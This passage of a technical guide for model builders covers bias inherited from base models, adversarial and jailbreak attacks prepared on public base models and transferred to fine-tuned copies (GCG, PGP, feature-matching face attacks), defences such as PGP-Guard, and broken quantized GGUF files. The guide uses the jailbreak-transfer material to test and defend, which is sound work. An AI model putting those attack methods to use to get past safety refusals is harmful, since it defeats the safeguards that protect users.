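In one experiment, the debiasing stage used posts from the social network Gab, and the later fine-tuning used posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The table shows accuracy on harmless *New York Times* sentences that mention a group, and how unevenly false positives fell on different groups in a set of artificial sentences (lower is better). The last column is the F1 score, which accounts for both missed hate speech and false positives (higher is better).

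| Training | Accuracy on harmless sentences | Unevenness | F1 on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront only | 73.1% | 11.5 | 53.7 |
| Gab without the penalty, then Stormfront | 77.0% | 8.3 | 55.8 |
| Gab with the penalty, then Stormfront | 81.2% | 6.9 | 56.4 |
| Stormfront only, with the penalty | 83.7% | 3.8 | 51.5 |

The debiased base produced a fairer classifier than ordinary training did, without making it worse at detecting hate speech. But about half of the gain in accuracy on harmless sentences, and more than half of the gain in evenness, came from the extra hate-speech training alone. The results also varied considerably between runs, by about 10 points for accuracy on harmless sentences. Applying the penalty directly in the final training reduced bias most, but made the classifier slightly worse at detecting hate speech.

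The method failed on another task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. A model fine-tuned directly from RoBERTa scored 8.0 points higher on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that contradict them. Training first on biographies raised the gap to 10.5, and debiasing during that stage lowered it only to 9.3, so skipping the stage would have been better.

Freezing a debiased base model's layers may not preserve the improvement, and it can make detection worse. When Jin and colleagues froze the layers in the Gab-to-Stormfront experiment, accuracy on harmless sentences fell from 81.2% to 64.6%, and the F1 score fell from 56.4 to 47.3. From Stormfront to Gab, freezing reduced bias, but detection again got worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and falls back on simple cues, such as group words.

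Jin and colleagues probably had more success than Steed and colleagues because they debiased the model on a task much like the final one. The penalty trained it not to treat group words as signs of hate speech, a mistake it might have made again in the final task. SentDebias removes a general gender direction, and the model can relearn the association from biographies full of stereotypes. If a model card describes a base as debiased, the builder should find out on which task and still test the result.

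### Correcting the fine-tuning data

Builders usually have more control over their own data than over the base model. Wang and Russakovsky tested how much builders would have to change that data, using faces with bags under the eyes. In the test data, 20% of the faces with this attribute were women's. They fine-tuned MoCo, a base model trained on unlabeled images, on 1,024 faces. They varied the share of women in the fine-tuning data, first by choosing different pictures and then by weighting the same pictures differently, and kept the test data unchanged.

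| Share of women among the faces with eye bags | AUC, different pictures | Gap | AUC, reweighted pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A higher AUC means better recognition of eye bags. The gap is the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men, so −0.46 means that the model's rate of wrongly detecting eye bags was 46 percentage points higher for men. Raising the share of women to 30% cut the gap by about two-fifths without lowering the AUC. At 40%, the gap almost disappeared and the AUC fell slightly.

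Reweighting is simple to do. To raise a group's share from 20% to 40%, the builder multiplies the error on each of its examples by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and the error on each of the others by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. It adds no new faces, however, and makes the model depend more on the few women it has. A standard formula for the effective number of examples is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each example's weight. For 20 women and 80 men it gives

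(20 × 2 + 80 × 0.75)² / (20 × 2² + 80 × 0.75²) = 10,000 / 125 = 80.

The 100 reweighted pictures therefore carry about as much information as 80 ordinary ones. This may partly explain why collecting different pictures reduced the gap more.

Changing the data can also change which base model is better. In chair recognition, a base trained on pictures of places had an AUC of 0.84 and a gap of −0.024, while MoCo had 0.81 and −0.015. A builder worried about bias might have chosen MoCo. After the team raised the share of women among the chair pictures from 20% to 40%, the places model kept its AUC of 0.84 and its gap shrank to −0.002, better than MoCo on both measures.

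The same approach helped with groups that the base model had rarely seen. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned models to recognize household objects in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes worldwide. They used 128 pictures, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from a collection that mostly shows richer regions. A base trained on ImageNet reached an accuracy of 8.4%, and one trained on more geographically varied pictures reached 13.1%. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, or about 13 more pictures from that collection, lifted the ImageNet model to 21.7%. Adding these few relevant examples improved accuracy more than switching to the more varied base did, though all three accuracies are too low for real use.

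Rebalancing doesn't always work. When Steed and colleagues evened out the she/her and he/him biographies within each occupation, the pattern of error gaps still correlated at 0.94 with the original. They point out that resampling changes how often a group appears but not the sentences it appears in. If biographies of female surgeons contain less detail about their operations, for example, adding more of these biographies won't give the classifier the missing evidence. A builder with this problem may need to collect or write better examples for the group the model gets wrong.

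The image experiments were also simpler than most real tasks, with one attribute and two groups at a time. All of them used a single network design, ResNet-50, so the exact proportions in the table can't be assumed to suit other models. A language model with billions of parameters might need quite different ones.

### Correcting the prompt

A builder who uses a model only through prompts has no fine-tuning data to rebalance, and asking the model for fair answers has little effect. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Apple study, tested such instructions on Llama 3 8B. The model's average gap was 27.8%. It fell to 25.8% when the prompt told the model to promote gender equality, and rose only to 32.8% when the prompt told it to embrace misogyny.

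Sivakumar and colleagues later tested more elaborate methods on the same model:

| Method | Average gap | Average accuracy where one answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8% | 94.9% |
| Asking the model to explain stereotypes first | 29.0% | 94.0% |
| Asking it to reconsider its answer | 29.6% | 93.6% |
| Asking first with neutral placeholders, then with the original words | 5.7% | 90.3% |
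| Adding statements such as "most flutists are men" | 9.3% | 96.0% |

Neutral placeholders reduced the correlation with the original bias to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B, but only to 0.88 in Llama 3 70B, 0.93 in Falcon and 0.95 in Mistral. The statements that contradict stereotypes changed the correlation to −0.47 in Llama 3 8B, so the remaining bias tended to run the other way. Strengthening these statements from "most" to "all" had little effect on the pattern in Falcon. No method worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

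A prompt with 100 worked examples that contradicted stereotypes, chosen mostly from the occupations with the worst bias, reduced Llama 3 8B's average gap to about 15%, but the correlation was still 0.91.

Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that models with better reasoning may respond better to such prompts. Their evidence is weak, because it comes from only four models, and Llama 3 70B scored highest on a reasoning test but responded less to the placeholders than Llama 3 8B did. Switching to the larger Llama without a debiasing prompt reduced the average gap from 27.8% to 9.9%. For a builder who can't fine-tune, trying another base model is at least as promising as rewriting the prompt.

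### A procedure for the finished model

1. Test the group gaps on the finished task. Choose the error that would harm people, such as overlooking qualified applicants, and measure it separately for each group. The test set should include unclear cases in about the proportion that real users will bring. For a prompted model, test with the final prompt.

2. Fine-tune a second base model on the same data and compare the gaps. Use the same settings where possible and repeat each run a few times with different random seeds, as Wang and Russakovsky did. If one base gives a clearly larger gap, the difference comes from the base. If both give the same gap, the fine-tuning data are the more likely cause, though two models that learned from similar web pages may also share a bias.

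3. Rebalance the fine-tuning data. Add real examples of the group that the model gets wrong, especially examples that contradict the pattern in its errors, or reweight the existing ones if no more are available. Change the proportions in small steps. If only the output layer was trained, try full fine-tuning as well.

4. Retest on the original test set, which should not be rebalanced along with the training data. Check every group and the overall accuracy, since closing one gap can open another. Then repeat the test on the copy that users will run, because compression can add bias of its own.

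Small groups need particular care in steps 1 and 4. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors who compare a single figure with a fixed threshold raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. A gap between two error rates p₁ and p₂, measured on n₁ and n₂ people, has a standard error of about

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂].

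Suppose a classifier misses 10% of 400 men and 20% of 40 women. The gap is 10 points with a standard error of 6.5, so the 95% range runs from about −3 to 23 points and includes zero. With 400 women, the range would be about 5 to 15, and the builder could be fairly confident that the gap is real. For groups smaller than about 40, this formula becomes unreliable, and Ferrara uses Bayesian methods instead. These methods can't make up for missing data, so a builder who finds no significant gap in a tiny group should report the range and collect more examples.

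If the gap remains after switching to a different base and better data, the builder can let the model decide only the clear cases and send the rest to a person. In the surgeon example, the classifier treated men and women differently only when a biography was vague. If the builder accepts scores above 1, rejects scores below −1 and refers everything in between, the man's and the woman's vague biographies would both go to a reviewer. The builder should then test the reviewer's decisions for the same gap.

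## Test attacks prepared on the public base model

Unlike an inherited bias, which shows up on ordinary inputs, some inherited weaknesses appear only when someone searches for inputs that make the model fail. Searching is much easier with the weights, because they let an attacker calculate how each small change to an input affects the output. An attacker who can't get the downstream model's weights can search on the public base model instead, even if nobody has tampered with it.

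The attacker needs to know or guess the parent model. Not naming it gives the builder only limited protection, since comparing outputs often reveals it, as the provenance tests showed. Limiting queries doesn't help much either, because the attacker searches for attacks on the public model and may need only a few attempts on the real system.

### Why matching features fool any output layer

A classifier with frozen features can be written as g(f(x)). Here f is the base model's feature extractor, which turns an input x into a list of numbers, and g is the builder's new output layer. The attacker has f but not g. Suppose the attacker alters a picture until its features equal those of a different picture t. If x′ is the altered picture, then

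f(x′) = f(t), so g(f(x′)) = g(f(t)).

The output layer g receives the same numbers in both cases, so it gives the same output, however the builder trained it. If t is a photograph of a company's director, a face-recognition system built this way will identify x′ as the director too.

An exact match is rarely possible, but a close one is usually enough. When g is linear, the gap between the scores of two classes is w·f(x) + b, where w is the difference between their weights. If the features move by Δf, the gap changes by at most

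‖w‖ ‖Δf‖.

Suppose the system scores "director" at least 3 higher than every other name for t, and ‖w‖ is 0.5 in each comparison. Then it will also output "director" for any picture whose features are less than 6 away from those of t.

Full fine-tuning changes f as well as g, so a match on the public model no longer guarantees a match on the fine-tuned one. How well the attack works then depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the features, which researchers have to measure.

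### Early attacks on image classifiers

*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Bolun Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack based on feature matching. Wang and colleagues called the base model the teacher and the downstream model the student. According to Rezaei and Liu (2019) in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, the attacker had to know how many layers the student had copied and needed a picture of the person or object to imitate.

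Rezaei and Liu showed that an attacker does not need that picture. Their inputs drive one feature of the base model far above its normal value and keep the others near zero. The model then assigns the input, with great confidence, to the class that gives that feature the most weight. For example, suppose two classes give the feature weights of 0.05 and 0.04. At a value of 24, about the highest any feature reaches for a typical face, the scores differ by only 0.24, and the model is 56% confident in the first class. At a value of 1,000, the scores differ by 10, and its confidence is 99.995%.

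The attack was tested on a public face-recognition model whose output layer had been retrained to recognize five new people. About 88% of the prepared pictures made the model identify one of the five with at least 99% confidence, compared with 13% of photographs of strangers. With 20 people, the figure was 79%. The attacker can't choose which person the model identifies, but any authorized person may be enough to unlock a door. The pictures also don't have to look like faces, so a person watching would notice this attack more easily than an adversarial example.

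A system can stop this attack with a simple check that rejects inputs whose feature values are far above those of real faces. The highest value Rezaei and Liu saw for a real face was about 47, and when they capped the prepared pictures' values at 200, the attack almost never worked. The check would not catch the 2018 attack, whose pictures imitate the features of a real photograph.

### What full fine-tuning changes

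*Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) tested whether such attacks also work when the builder fine-tunes every layer. It used a public ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to alter pictures, then tried them on models for five other tasks. The table shows how often an altered picture changed a correct answer to a wrong one, with accuracy on unaltered pictures in brackets.

| Task | Frozen features | Full fine-tuning | Trained from scratch |
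|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 96% (84%) | 89% (82%) | 6% (71%) |
| Human actions | 92% (74%) | 74% (77%) | 6% (52%) |
| Indoor scenes | 89% (73%) | 55% (75%) | 7% (60%) |
| Bird species | 96% (67%) | 50% (78%) | 6% (70%) |
| Flowers | 86% (89%) | 14% (96%) | 3% (87%) |

Full fine-tuning reduced the attacks' average success rate from 92% to 56%, but the result varied widely between tasks. Fine-tuning on dogs probably changed the features little, because ImageNet already contains many dog breeds. Chin and colleagues found that, across all the models, attacks worked better when the fine-tuned model had stayed closer to its parent, whether measured by weights or by features.

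The alterations in this experiment could change each pixel by up to 40% of the full brightness range, which a person would easily see. The rates would probably be lower for alterations too small to notice, so the comparison between training methods is more informative than the rates themselves.

In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) used much smaller alterations. They first attacked each finished model using its own weights. On pictures of cat and dog breeds, a fully fine-tuned model was 90% accurate on normal pictures and 16% on altered ones. A model trained from scratch was 61% accurate on normal pictures but 40% on altered ones. On pictures of letters, a task that needs no pretraining, both models were almost perfect on normal pictures. On altered ones, the fine-tuned model was 3% accurate and the model trained from scratch was 99.9%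 accurate.

They attribute the difference to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a model predict the right label but usually make no sense to people. A tiny change to the input can destroy or imitate these patterns. Training on ImageNet produces many such features, and fine-tuning keeps those that are useful for the new task.

To check that the weakness came from the parent, Zhang and colleagues computed a single pattern on the ImageNet model and added it to the other models' test images. The pattern clearly reduced the fine-tuned models' accuracy but hardly affected the models trained from scratch. This is good evidence of inheritance, because both kinds of model had learned the same task from the same new data. The paper shows this result only in a chart.

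### Knowing only the base model

A real attacker may know which base model a builder used but not the new data or the fine-tuning method. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested how much each piece of information is worth. (A backbone is a base model used as a feature extractor. The study is also a chapter of a doctoral thesis, Arakelyan's *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2024).)

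The team trained 352 image classifiers from 21 public backbones, on four datasets. For some classifiers they trained only new output layers, and for others they trained all the weights. They treated each model in turn as the target and prepared attacks on other models from the same backbone. These other models represented an attacker's guesses about how the builder had trained the target. This gave about 20,000 comparisons. The team also tried a simpler attack that used only the backbone and altered each picture to move its features away from their original values.

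The simple attack worked nearly as well as one with full access to the target, and it beat almost all the attacks based on guesses. In a separate test on one backbone, having the backbone's weights helped an attacker at least as much, on average, as knowing everything about the builder's training except the weights. Builders therefore shouldn't expect much protection from keeping their fine-tuning data and settings secret.

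For the guess-based attacks, the most important thing the attacker didn't know was whether the builder had trained all the weights or only the output layers. The second most important was the dataset. Full fine-tuning made these attacks much weaker, which agrees with *Renofeation*, but the backbone-only attack worked well under both training methods.

Arakelyan and colleagues also found that it beat an attack that could only query the target, but they allowed that attack just ten queries per picture. They note elsewhere that query-based attacks usually need 1,000 to 100,000, so the comparison with full access is more convincing.

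### Jailbreaks on fine-tuned language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a dangerous request that it would normally refuse. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether jailbreaks found on a public chat model also work on private models fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned each of eight chat models on five harmless datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems. They then prepared prompts for 100 dangerous requests.

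Without a jailbreak, both the original and the fine-tuned models refused nearly all the requests. Li and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can sometimes damage refusals, and such damage here would have made the results hard to interpret.

The table shows the average success rate on the five models fine-tuned from each base. GCG is an established method for finding jailbreaks automatically, and PGP is the paper's new method. A prompt prepared on the base counts as a success if it worked on both the base and the fine-tuned model.

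| Base model | GCG, prepared on the base | GCG, with full access to the fine-tuned model | PGP, prepared on the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24% | 47% | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12% | 35% | 76% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17% | 44% | 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 18% | 48% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 59% | 86% |
| Gemma 7B | 24% | 65% | 67% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 40% | 70% | 86% |

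GCG attacks prepared with only the base model succeeded slightly less than half as often as those prepared with full access to the fine-tuned model. PGP, using only the base model, did better than GCG with full access. Keeping the fine-tuned weights secret still has some value, because AutoDAN, another established method, beat PGP on four of the eight families when it had full access.

The weakness also persisted after other kinds of adaptation. PGP worked about as well on models fine-tuned with LoRA, and 4-bit quantization changed its success rate by at most five percentage points. Further training on human preferences lowered it by 5 to 13 points. On two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with LoRA adapters, PGP succeeded 52–64% of the time, but Tan and colleagues didn't test full fine-tuning at that size. All eight base models in the table date from 2023 or 2024 and were fine-tuned with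 only one pass over the data, so the rates may differ for newer models or longer training.

### Evidence from inside the base model

Tan and colleagues also tried to predict from the base model's activations which jailbreak prompts would also work on a fine-tuned model. They recorded the activations for each prompt and trained a simple linear classifier on them, using results from some of the fine-tuned models. They then tested the classifier on a fine-tuned model they had left out.

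For Llama 2 7B, the predictions were right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer onward, even when the model left out was the only one trained on mathematics. The base model's activations therefore contain information about which attacks will survive fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues suggest that a successful jailbreak moves the activations away from the region that triggers refusals, and that harmless fine-tuning leaves that region mostly where it was.

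A classifier can predict something from features that don't cause it. But PGP uses the directions that these classifiers learned, and it transferred much better than the existing methods, which makes the explanation more plausible.

### Attacks from unrelated models

Prompts can also transfer between models that share no weights, so a successful attack doesn't by itself show inheritance. With GCG, prompts prepared on a model's own parent worked better than prompts from other models in all of the paper's comparisons. The parent's advantage was less consistent with PGP. Prompts from an unrelated base often succeeded more than 60% of the time, and those prepared on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's fine-tuned models than on Qwen's own.

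The definition of success also affects these comparisons. A prompt that fails on the model used to prepare it counts as a failure on every model, so a base that is hard to jailbreak will look like a poor source of attacks. This may partly explain why prompts from Llama 2 13B had an average success rate of only about 37% on the other families.

### Robust base models

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a model resist altered inputs, though it failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. At every training step, the developer has to search for an alteration that fools the model. If each search takes ten gradient calculations, training takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. If a developer does this during pretraining, the extra computation is needed only once, and everyone who builds on the checkpoint can benefit.

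The inequality for a linear output layer shows what builders gain. Suppose no alteration of a permitted size can move an input's features by more than r. The model's answer can't change as long as

score gap > ‖w‖ r.

With a gap of 3 and ‖w‖ of 0.5, the answer is safe if r is less than 6. The bound applies to any task, but the builder has to check the gap on the new data. It holds only while f stays frozen, because fine-tuning may make the features less stable. Exceeding the bound doesn't mean the answer will change, since a large movement in the features may do no harm if it doesn't favour another class.

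Zhang and colleagues measured how much small alterations to pictures of letters changed a network's features, relative to the size of the alteration. The average was 367 for a network trained on ImageNet and 33 for one trained on letters. The measure doesn't correct for the scale of the features, which may account for some of this elevenfold difference.

They also compared several defences on a ResNet-18. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on normal pictures, then on altered ones.

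| Training | Cat and dog breeds | Car models | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning | 90% → 16% | 81% → 19% | 96% → 1% |
| Adversarial pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning | 86% → 75% | 62% → 45% | 96% → 66% |
| Ordinary pretraining, adversarial fine-tuning | 40% → 32% | 70% → 44% | 81% → 75% |
| Adversarial training at both stages | 72% → 64% | 65% → 59% | 91% → 87% |
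| Adversarial pretraining, then fine-tuning with a penalty on unstable features | 86% → 78% | 65% → 53% | 96% → 89% |

A robust base model gave much of the protection even with ordinary fine-tuning. It reduced normal accuracy only slightly for cats and dogs, but by 19 points for the car classifier, perhaps because telling similar cars apart requires fine details that robust training teaches a network to ignore.

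In 2020 Hadi Salman and other researchers found that robust ImageNet models often transfer better than ordinary ones, even on unaltered pictures. In Zhang and colleagues' seven tasks, however, the robust base lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures in five, made no difference in one and raised it slightly on CIFAR-10. A builder should therefore compare both kinds of base on the intended task before choosing. These results also apply only to small alterations of pictures, and a base that resists them may still fail against larger ones.

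Adversarial training on the target task lets the builder choose which alterations matter, but it multiplies the computation needed for every fine-tuning run and can badly reduce accuracy, as it did for cats and dogs. The penalty on unstable features did better on that task. It adds a measure of how far the alterations move the features to the training error, so the builder still has to search for bad alterations at each step.

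### Moving the model away from its parent

Another option is to start from random weights, which reduces the attacks' success in the *Renofeation* table to 7% or less but also lowers accuracy by about 14 points on average. Chin and colleagues propose a compromise: the new model starts from random weights but learns to imitate the base model's features on the builder's pictures. They also randomly drop some features and average several saved versions of the weights, so that the new model doesn't copy the old features too exactly.

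They report accuracy close to that of fine-tuning and robustness close to that of training from scratch. The main training run took 90,000 steps, compared with 30,000 for fine-tuning. This is practical for a small image network but isn't realistic for a large language model, and neither is resetting layers to remove a backdoor. Resetting only the last few layers takes less compute but leaves the earlier features available to the attacker.

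For language models, Tan and colleagues propose a defence called PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the builder secretly reorders some of the base model's internal units and rescales others, without changing its outputs. This cut PGP's average success rate from 70% to 18% on models from Llama 2 7B and from 89% to 31% on those from DeepSeek 7B, with no noticeable loss of ability. The best existing defence they tested cut the rates only to 55% and 67%.

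Reordering can't explain this result. Let P be the reordering, θ the original weights and ∇L the gradient of the error. One training step on the reordered model gives

Pθ − ηP∇L = P(θ − η∇L),

which is the reordered version of the normally trained model. With the same data in the same order, the two models still give the same answers after any number of steps, apart from rounding errors. The protection must therefore come mainly from the rescaling, which does affect training. If the builder multiplies a weight by 10 and the optimizer moves it by a fixed amount, the move has only a tenth of its normal effect.

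The paper's main tests of PGP-Guard use only PGP, so a builder can't assume that the defence stops other jailbreaks. Before fine-tuning, the base model and its rescaled copy answer every prompt identically, so any protection depends on what the fine-tuning does. Until someone tests the defence independently, it is best to treat it as experimental and to compare finished models built with and without it.

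### The parent-attack test

A builder can find out how exposed a fine-tuned model is by preparing attacks on its public base model and running them on the fine-tuned one. The builder needs the correct base model, which the provenance checks should have identified, and an unrelated model of similar size and ability for comparison.

1. Choose inputs that the finished model handles correctly. For a classifier, these are pictures it labels correctly. For a chat model, they are requests from a standard safety benchmark that it refuses.
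2. Prepare attacks on the parent and on the unrelated model with the same established testing tool, the same limits on alterations and the same computing time. Don't use the finished model at this stage.
3. Add a control. For pictures, use random alterations of the same size. For a chat model, use the plain requests, repeated a few times, since some refusals fail by chance.
4. Run everything on the finished model in the form that users will get, because compression alone can weaken refusals.
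5. Record whether each attack worked on the model used to prepare it and whether it worked on the finished one. If an automatic judge scores the answers, a person should check a sample.

The results need two rates. Suppose a tester prepares 200 prompts on each model:

| Prompts prepared on | Worked there | Also worked on the finished model | Share of all prompts | Share of those that worked there |
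|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parent | 160 | 80 | 40% | 50% |
| An unrelated model | 60 | 30 | 15% | 50% |

The parent is more useful to an attacker here because it yields 80 working prompts, while the unrelated model, which was harder to jailbreak, yields 30. But working prompts from the two models were equally likely to transfer to the finished model, so the result doesn't show that it inherited a particular weakness. If the last column had shown 50% and 15%, inheritance would be the more likely explanation, and a second unrelated model would help to confirm it.

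When inheritance is the likely cause, the builder can try another base or a robust version of the same one. If attacks from both models transfer well, a different base may not help much, and the builder should work on the finished model's defences. Distinguishing a 24% rate from a 10% rate takes about 110 inputs per source, by the formula for matched prompts.

A low success rate with one attack method doesn't mean the model is safe. Against the fine-tuned DeepSeek models, GCG prompts prepared on the base model succeeded 17% of the time, and AutoDAN prompts succeeded 79% of the time. The builder should use at least two different methods and judge the model by the higher success rate.

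## Check quantized and converted copies for files that do not work

Every test so far assumes that the copy being tested works, but some published copies don't. Even without tampering, a converted model can load normally and answer at full speed but be unable to write a one-line function. Such a model may even do well on a security test, because any exploit it inserted into its code wouldn't work either.

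### What a converter does

A converter that writes GGUF files handles four kinds of content:

| Content | What the converter does | A fault that produces no error message |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copies each matrix, usually rounding it to fewer bits | The rounding is too coarse for this model |
| Tokenizer | Copies the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text | The runtime splits text by a default rule, and the model gets token sequences unlike those in its training |
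| Prompt template | Copies the small program that lays out the conversation | The runtime uses a generic layout, and the model can't tell where its turn begins or ends |
| Metadata | Writes settings such as the token that ends an answer | The model runs on until it reaches the length limit |

These faults raise no error because a language model computes next-token probabilities from any valid token sequence and any weights of the right shape. The runtime can detect a matrix of the wrong size but not a bad answer.

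The name of a format is only a rough guide to its precision. Q3_K_M, for example, gives some matrices more bits than others. Formats in this family also store weights in blocks of 256, so they don't fit a matrix whose row length isn't a multiple of 256. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B has rows of 896 weights, or three and a half blocks. The quantizer therefore falls back to 4-bit formats for many of its matrices, and the model's nominal 2-bit and 3-bit files use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight.

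### The importance matrix

The quantizer splits each block into groups of weights that share a scale. It stores each weight as a small whole number, called a code, so that the weight is roughly scale × code. (Some formats also store an offset.) The quantizer tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest rounding error.

Some rounding errors matter more than others, because some weights multiply much larger inputs. An importance matrix, or imatrix, records which ones. To make it, someone runs the full-precision model on sample text and saves statistics of the activations that enter each layer. The quantizer then chooses the scale and codes that minimize roughly

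Σ hᵢ (wᵢ − scale × codeᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is the average squared input that weight wᵢ multiplies.

Suppose two weights of 0.30 and 0.50 have to share one stored value. Without an importance matrix, the best compromise is 0.40, an error of 0.10 on each. If the average squared inputs are 9 and 1, the expected squared error in the layer's output is

9 × 0.10² + 1 × 0.10² = 0.10,

assuming that the two inputs are uncorrelated. With an importance matrix, the quantizer picks the weighted average, 0.32. The errors are now 0.02 and 0.18, and the expected squared error falls to

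9 × 0.02² + 1 × 0.18² = 0.036.

The file is no larger, and the output error is about a third of what it was. The difference matters most at two or three bits, where each weight can take few values. llama.cpp requires an importance matrix for its very lowest-bit formats, but not for Q2_K or the Q3_K formats.

### Seven official files that don't work

Ollama is a popular program for running models locally, with an official library of GGUF files. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 of these files in August 2026, all but 14 of them quantized. The files covered every version from 15 model lines that was no larger than 8 GB, could follow instructions and write code, and had a stated precision.

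Each file was first tested on 15 easy Python tasks. If it solved at most two, while high-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least eight, it was then tested on all 164 tasks in HumanEval+, a standard set of programming problems. Seven files (2.3%) failed both rounds. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six.

All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit copies of models with at most four billion parameters: four of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, one of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini and two of Llama 3.2 1B. The census included 48 such copies, so about one in seven was useless. None of the other 257 files failed this way. The one-in-seven rate is only a rough guide, because Patodiya defined the group after seeing the results and the failures come from only three models.

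One task was to write a function that returns the length of a string. The 2-bit Qwen file produced a stream of unrelated words. A 3-bit one wrote a polite introduction, the first line of the function and a description of what it does, but no code to carry it out. Someone who glanced at that answer might not notice anything wrong.

To check whether the files were damaged, Patodiya downloaded the original weights for the Qwen and Phi models and repeated the conversion without an importance matrix, since the files' metadata showed no sign of one. All five rebuilt files matched Ollama's in every tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix), though the Phi file matched only after Patodiya restored an older mix of formats. The rebuilt files also failed, so the problem was a conversion recipe that didn't suit the models, not damage to Ollama's copies.

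Patodiya then rebuilt the Qwen files with an importance matrix, keeping the weights, software and mix of formats the same. The last column shows how a smaller model of the same family performed with the original recipe.

| Format | 3B model without importance matrix (of 164) | 3B model with importance matrix (of 164) | 1.5B model without importance matrix (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 | 13 |
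| Q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 | 15 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 | 15 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 | 15 |

The ranges arise mainly because Patodiya made one importance matrix from Wikipedia articles and another from Python code. At each level, the copy quantized with the code matrix solved 6 to 13 more tasks than the one quantized with the Wikipedia matrix.

An importance matrix improved three of the four formats, but they still solved fewer tasks than Ollama's ordinary 4-bit file of the 3B model, which solves 132. Nobody has explained why the improved 2-bit file did better than the 3-bit ones, or why the same recipe broke the 3B model but not the 1.5B model. A builder can't predict either result from the recipe or the model's size, so each file needs its own test.

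Phi-3.5-mini also improved, from 21 tasks to 37, in a comparison that used llama.cpp's current mix of formats. The failures of the two Llama files remain unexplained. Patodiya didn't rebuild the files because the original weights are gated behind a licence. Another publisher's copies, made with an importance matrix, failed too.

### How the first diagnosis went wrong

In the first version of the paper, Patodiya called the Qwen and Phi files defective conversions after comparing them with working copies of the same models made by a volunteer known as bartowski. But bartowski had used an importance matrix and Ollama had not, so the comparison couldn't show whether the files were damaged or just made with poor quantization settings. A GitHub user suggested that the importance matrix might explain the difference, and the rebuilds confirmed it.

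Downloading a second copy of a model to check the first can mislead a builder, because both copies may contain the same tensors. Ollama's Phi-3.5 file, for example, has the same tensors as three files that other publishers uploaded to Hugging Face. Someone who tried all four might conclude that the model can't work at two bits, even though they had tested only one set of tensors. Comparing file hashes would expose only two of the three duplicates, because the third has different metadata.

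Ollama's library still contained the five files, unchanged, in October 2026. Its pages had no warning about the failures and no explanation of how Ollama had quantized the files.

### Faults in the tokenizer and the template

Before a tokenizer looks up tokens, a pre-tokenizer splits the text into rough pieces, for instance at spaces or between letters and digits. In 2024, llama.cpp's maintainers found that many GGUF files didn't record which splitting rule their model needed, so the runtime used a default that was wrong "in almost all cases". The maintainers fixed the converter, but the fix didn't change files already published. Two years later, Patodiya found that 26 of the 305 official files still had no pre-tokenizer type.

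Fourteen of the 26, all copies of deepseek-coder-6.7B and StarCoder2-15B, work despite the omission. The other 12 are all the tested versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B, and none of them solved more than six of the 15 easy tasks. Even the unquantized version solved only 16 of 164 problems, or about 10%. Its developers, using their own prompt, report 65.2% on the original HumanEval, which has the same problems but weaker tests.

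The default rule changes 6 to 8% of the tokens in the prompts, mostly in the spacing and indentation, which are part of Python's grammar. About 59% of the answers from these 12 files were not valid Python, and half of those were invalid because of indentation. This suggests that the tokenizer is the cause, but Patodiya does not conclude that it is, because the other 14 files work without the record.

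The evidence on missing templates is stronger because the same copies were tested with and without a template. Two community copies of deepseek-coder-6.7B had no template, so the runtime used a generic layout instead. In 28 of 30 answers, the model went on to invent a conversation. With the layout specified by the model's developers, one copy's score rose from 16 to 98 of the 164 tasks and the other's from 18 to 101.

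### What went wrong with Kimi K2

Even when a template is present, it can produce a bad prompt if the software that runs it supplies the wrong information. The best-documented case is Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI that many other companies offer as an online service. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* reports that the model's performance varied between those vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it.

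Moonshot's verifier sends a vendor a fixed set of requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It concentrates on tool calls, in which a model asks the surrounding software to run a search, for example. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a testing toolkit that includes a version of the verifier, the main measure is an F1 score for the decision to call a tool:

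F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + vendor only + official only).

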